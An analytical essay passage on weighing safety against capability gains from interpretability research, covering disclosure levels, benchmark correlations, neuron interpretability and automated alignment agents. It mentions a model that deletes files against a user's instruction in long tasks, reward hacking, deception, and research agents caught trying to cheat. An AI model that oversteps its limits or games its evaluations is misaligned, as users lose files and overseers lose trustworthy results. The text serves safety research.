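Suppose an analyst with privileged access studies how a closed model behaves in long tasks. The user has told the model not to delete any files. A probe for whether the model still represents this instruction scores 0.9 at the start but 0.3 after 50,000 tokens, and by then the model sometimes deletes files. The analyst traces the defect to a few attention heads that stop retrieving the instruction once enough text follows it. Repairing the defect would make the model safer, because it would stay within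 the limits it was given, and more useful, because the same heads help it keep track of what the user asked for.

At the first level, only the analyst's team knows. The team can repeat the experiment and look for the same defect in other models it has access to. If the team doesn't train models, its knowledge doesn't advance the frontier, but the closed model keeps deleting files.

At the second level, the team tells the developer, and the effect depends on how much the team explains. If the developer learns only that the model drops early instructions, it could delay the release or have its software repeat those instructions every 10,000 tokens. If it also learns about the attention heads, it could change the design of its next model, which might then handle long tasks better than any rival. This developer would gain a commercial advantage and its customers would be safer, but other developers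 and their customers would not benefit.

At the third level, the finding goes to a trusted group of the kind Hobbhahn and Chan proposed. The developer would first have to agree, since the finding includes details of its model's architecture. Independent researchers could then test the claim on open-weight models. They might discover that the probe is inaccurate on long texts because the analyst trained it on short ones, in which case the deletions need another explanation. Evaluators could check other closed models for the same fault.

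Soares's condition becomes difficult to apply if the group also includes a safety team at a rival company. The team has promised not to use what it learns to advance capabilities, but the repair would make the rival's model both more capable and safer. Forbidding the repair would leave the rival's customers with a model that deletes their files, while allowing it would mean also allowing many other improvements with some safety benefit.

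At the fourth level, the team publishes its findings. Every developer can then repair the defect, and anyone can criticise the experiment. Attackers learn that a long enough document may cause a model to stop following its limits. Researchers who design models learn that early instructions can lose their effect under ordinary attention, and may invent a replacement that improves performance on every long task, as the Stanford group did with induction heads. Waiting until developers have repaired their models would protect users from most attackers, but it would only delay the new design, because a general fact about attention remains useful after the defect is gone.

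## How can the safety gain be weighed against the capability gain?

Repairing the attention heads in that example would make the model both safer and more useful, but nobody has a common unit for comparing the two gains. Researchers have made general arguments about whether an insight adds more to safety or to capability, and some have tried to measure the balance with benchmarks.

### Who gains more from the same insight?

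Marius Hobbhahn argued that many interpretability tools have a "defender's advantage", meaning that they help people align models (make them behave as intended) much more than they help people build more capable ones. He borrowed the idea from biosecurity, where some knowledge helps defenders more than attackers. Research into ventilation, for example, helps protect people against a pandemic but doesn't help anyone start one.

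The comparison with ventilation is too favourable, because nobody can turn a ventilation system into a virus, whereas a developer can use the same probe to monitor a model for cheating and to train a better model. Hobbhahn himself expected the advantage to disappear when researchers understand a system well enough to improve it but don't know why the improvement works. His example of a project with some risk was Nanda's analysis of grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples and begins to generalise only much later. Explaining the delay might help developers make large models learn faster. Nanda replied that the work was specific to toy models and that any effect on the frontier would be indirect and extremely hard to predict. This is somewhat reassuring, but the induction heads study also got its best evidence from small models, and it led to H3 within a year.

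Critics answer that an insight will mostly be used to improve capabilities, because far more people work on capabilities than on alignment and capabilities are probably easier to improve. If 20 developers look for uses of a finding for every safety researcher who does, most of its uses will be in building stronger models, even if the finding suits both purposes equally well.

The number of uses is a poor measure of their value, though. If developers have 40 promising ideas and enough computing power to test ten, a forty-first idea hardly helps them. But if safety researchers have only one test for deception, and it misses half of all cases, adding a second test that independently misses half would reduce the misses to a quarter of cases. A new method may therefore matter most where few exist, as a commenter on H3 argued.

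The argument works well for ordinary ideas but badly for exceptional ones, because developers will drop the other 40 ideas if the 41st is as good as the Transformer. The argument also depends on safety researchers being able to turn the insight into a working method, and the commenter admitted that alignment might be too hard for most interpretability work to help.

### Do narrow questions leak less?

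The critic who blamed exploratory research for H3 wanted researchers to study a model's values instead. A researcher who studies how a model represents honesty can predict roughly what the result will be useful for, and can publish only the parts that relate to honesty.

Hobbhahn thought nearly the opposite. In his view, understanding one specific phenomenon very well may give defenders almost no advantage, while general methods such as circuit analysis give them a clearer one. But his example of a risky phenomenon was grokking, which concerns how quickly models learn, while the critic was thinking of values. Both topics are narrow, but only grokking offers developers something they want, so a study's subject seems a better guide to its risk than its breadth. When Anthropic found the direction that represented awareness of being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5, it learned something important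 about that model's safety but very little about how to build a stronger one.

Research on a safety topic can still be risky. Another participant worried that studies of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, could help somebody strengthen that awareness. Lawrence Chan replied that anyone who wanted to do that could probably learn more by testing the model's behaviour than by looking inside it. If he is right, the interpretability research adds little to the risk.

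Narrow research also has a drawback, because people who study only known dangers may miss others. Exploratory work is more likely to help with a problem that nobody has yet thought to target.

### Can benchmarks measure the balance?

The proposal to check whether safety research raises general capability scores would replace such arguments with measurements. Researchers would measure a model's safety and general capabilities before and after applying a method. Suppose a method raises the detection rate for trojans (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) from 60% to 80%. If general accuracy stays at 70%, the method has improved safety with no measured capability gain. If accuracy also rises to 75%, the method has a capabilities externality.

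The comparison is only as good as the safety test, and many safety tests turn out to measure something close to general capability. *Safetywashing* showed this in 2024 with a simple procedure:

1. Collect the scores of several dozen language models on standard capability benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and general knowledge.
2. Find the single weighted combination of those scores that accounts for most of the variation between models. This is each model's capabilities score, and for chat models it accounted for about 71% of the variation.
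3. Rank the models by capabilities score and by safety score, and calculate how closely the two rankings agree.

The result is 100% if the rankings are identical, about zero if they are unrelated, and negative if more capable models tend to be less safe. The table gives some results for chat models, with every test scored so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
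|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| TAP | Resisting automated jailbreaks | −43% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking hazardous biological knowledge | −88% |

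*Safetywashing* found that about half of the safety benchmarks it tested tracked capability closely. A company could improve its score on any of these by training a bigger model and present the result as progress in safety. *Safetywashing* also warns that people tend to label research as safety research because a safety team did it, which is a reasonable worry about interpretability.

The result can depend on the measure used, as tests of calibration show. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. A model with 50% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated if half its answers are right, and so is a model with 90% confidence if 90% are right. But the Brier score, where lower is better, also rewards accuracy, so the first model scores 0.25 and the second 0.09. Across chat models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of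 calibration error alone had a 20% correlation.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found the same problem in newer tests of AI agents. One of them, R-Judge, has models read records of what agents did and decide which records are unsafe. Its headline measure is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores

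F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

With π = 0.527, that comes to 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all five distinguished safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Whether R-Judge tracks capability also depends on the measure. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records that a model correctly judged safe had a correlation of only 0.16. Small samples were also misleading, since the second correlation was 0.85 when Wang and colleagues tested nine models but 0.16 with 20 models.

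In some recent results, differences in capability do not fully explain differences in safety. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of how models apply human rights to people's lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general improvement would predict. This supports the idea that researchers can improve safety separately, though neither result concerns interpretability.

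*Safetywashing* left interpretability out of its analysis because the field had no well-established benchmarks. Even with good benchmarks, comparing scores would only measure what a method does to one model. It would miss the most important effect here, which is that much interpretability research produces explanations that other people use later, as happened with induction heads. Detecting that effect would require following citations and interviewing designers for years, long after the decision to publish. Comparing scores can therefore help classify training penalties and steering methods, but it can't show that an idea is safe to publish.

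It is also hard to decide what the safety score should include. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that people may judge GPT-5 worse than GPT-2 because GPT-5 can produce harmful output, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 could not. A method might therefore improve a model's honesty score while making the model more dangerous if misused.

### Why a clean record is weak evidence

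If researchers can't measure an idea's later effects, they might look at how often past ideas did harm. Suppose one interpretability paper in a hundred brings more capable models forward by six months, and the other 99 do nothing. The average effect is

0.01 × 6 months = 0.06 months per paper,

or about two days. The chance that a group publishes 20 such papers and every one is harmless is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

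So the group has an 82% chance of a clean record, even though 20 papers together speed up capabilities by 1.2 months on average. Someone who initially gave equal odds to this view and the view that such papers never do harm should still give the first view a 45% chance after seeing the clean record. Under the first view, the probability of a clean record would fall below 5% only after almost 300 papers.

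Secrecy weakens the evidence further. If developers reveal only half of the cases where a paper helped them, the chance that 20 papers all look harmless rises to about 90%.

The one-in-a-hundred figure is invented, and the true rate could be far lower. None of the four historical cases clearly brought frontier models forward by six months. The example shows only that a short record isn't enough to distinguish a safe field from one with a small chance of a large effect.

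Safety gains may be just as rare and large. Suppose one of the same hundred papers saves researchers a year of work on detecting deception, but the hundred together bring stronger models six months closer. Researchers then have six months less to work on every other safety problem. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much of the total danger comes from deception, and people disagree widely about that.

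### Do the benefit and the risk grow together?

Several participants in the 2023 debate suspected that interpretability would become valuable for safety at about the same time as it became dangerous for advancing capabilities. Cammarata's essay on neurons, published on 15 October 2026, helps examine this claim because it describes what large-scale success might look like.

Researchers had largely given up on explaining models one neuron at a time, because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who had helped make it famous, looked again and decided that it detects V shapes. It also responds to foxes' faces and the corners of pool tables, but not to a snail's shell. A 30 October revision of the essay, which Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings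 Challenge Black Box Assumptions* describes, clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to mix unrelated meanings started with one meaning and added related ones. In a language model, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Another responded to "pr", to some encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words in them.

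In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. According to the Hindustan Times, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of these neurons have one main meaning. For the newer Qwen3-32B, he counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with small related branches, that 7% have two related functions, and that 2–4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models as large as Kimi K3.

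The main concern with the GPT-2 XL figure is what the essay counts as a single meaning. Chance matters less, because a sample of 500 is large enough to put the figure within about four percentage points. Nanda thinks the essay's definition is too generous, and some of its examples still look like mixtures to him. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* quotes him as saying the work is "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". With enough ingenuity, a person can find something in common among almost any five pictures. A stricter check would have one person describe a neuron and another use that description to predict how it responds to new inputs.

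Nanda also doubts that describing each neuron well would amount to understanding the model. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. thezvi adds that the two figures in the widely repeated jump from 1.7% to 90% aren't directly comparable because they come from different models. When he wrote, the technical companion paper that might settle some of this had not yet come out.

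The field's history is another reason for caution. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the excitement over sparse autoencoders in 2023, when researchers found a feature that seemed to mean "God" in a small model. They later found that such features could respond to vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection.

Separate research supports a more modest version of Cammarata's view. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's activity about as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and they used neurons to trace circuits. This suggests that analysts may often be able to skip the autoencoders, though it doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning. Skipping them would save most of the computing power in the 60-layer worked example, so more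 groups could study large models, whether to improve safety or capability.

If Cammarata is right, the safety benefits could be substantial. Auditors could see which parts make up a behaviour such as deception, whereas today they have at most one rough direction for it. They could also check whether a repair removed those parts or only moved them.

The same map would help developers. Cammarata lists bad learning as one reason a neuron might look confused, and attributes it to poor design or poor training data. A list of confused neurons would therefore also be a list of faults in the training process. Developers might use it to improve the data or delete neurons that do nothing useful. Nobody has shown a gain of this kind from his work, but similar debugging led to registers and sink terms.

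His account also makes narrow research less attractive. He argues that each neuron an analyst explains makes its neighbours easier to explain, so mapping the whole network may be easier than finding "deception" among thousands of unexplained neurons. On that view, safety researchers would have to build the general map first, which would be useful to everyone. He also reports that bigger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise, which would favour companies with the largest models.

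The benefit and the risk probably grow together for general maps of this kind, but they don't have to for findings about one model. The Sonnet 4.5 audit showed that researchers can get some of the benefit from simple methods without a complete map, but nobody knows whether those methods will keep working on stronger models.

### When AI agents do the research

The staffing argument assumes that people do the work. Cammarata already relied on AI tools to examine neurons, and AI agents can now run whole experiments. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking.

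Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU and received its scores. It then posted the results for the others and tried again. For each safety benchmark, the score was the share of the remaining gap that the method closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

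A model that improved from 0.4 to 0.7 on a benchmark with a maximum of 1 would have closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks. Unlike an ordinary average, a geometric mean is zero if any share is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving one score and neglecting another.

Anthropic reports that the agents found methods that worked for all ten problems, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. The improvements also appeared on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For deception, the agents' methods closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for methods that human safety researchers proposed. The comparison is unfair to the humans, who had up to eight hours and no chance to revise their ideas after a test. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly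 150 attempts, so luck inflates it somewhat.

For sycophancy, nearly all the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and they used steering, an interpretability technique, to get cleaner examples. Steering helped make the training data, and the reward contained no probe for the model to evade.

The experiment resembles the proposal to measure safety and capability side by side, but it checked only for capability losses. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if the model did clearly worse on tests of knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. This rules out a large loss on those tests but not a capabilities externality, because a method that improved all three scores would have passed. Anthropic acknowledges that the accepted methods may have damaged abilities nobody measured, and that it didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement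 learning on other tasks.

A developer could also replace the agents' safety benchmarks with capability benchmarks and change little else in the procedure. Anthropic has released the software so that others can align their own models, but the release also makes this substitution easier. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At that price, agents could relieve the shortage of safety researchers, but they could just as easily add to the larger capabilities workforce. If both fields double their output, safety research stays as far behind as before, and people have half as much time to check the results.

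Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether models can speed up alignment research as much as they speed up work on their successors. According to Anthropic's September index of automated research, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This overall share doesn't show whether safety or capability work gained more, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

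AI agents do best on tasks that a computer can score, and capabilities research has plenty of them. Safety research has some, including the ten that Chen and colleagues chose, but no benchmark exists for a form of deception that nobody has noticed. A monitor also found agents trying to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, and Anthropic is only cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most attempts.

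Automation also makes rare effects more likely to occur at least once. If agents let a group produce 200 papers instead of 20, and each paper still has a one-in-a-hundred chance of advancing capabilities by six months, the chance that none of them does falls from 82% to 13%. The chance of a rare safety discovery rises in the same way, provided somebody can tell it from a method that merely scores well.
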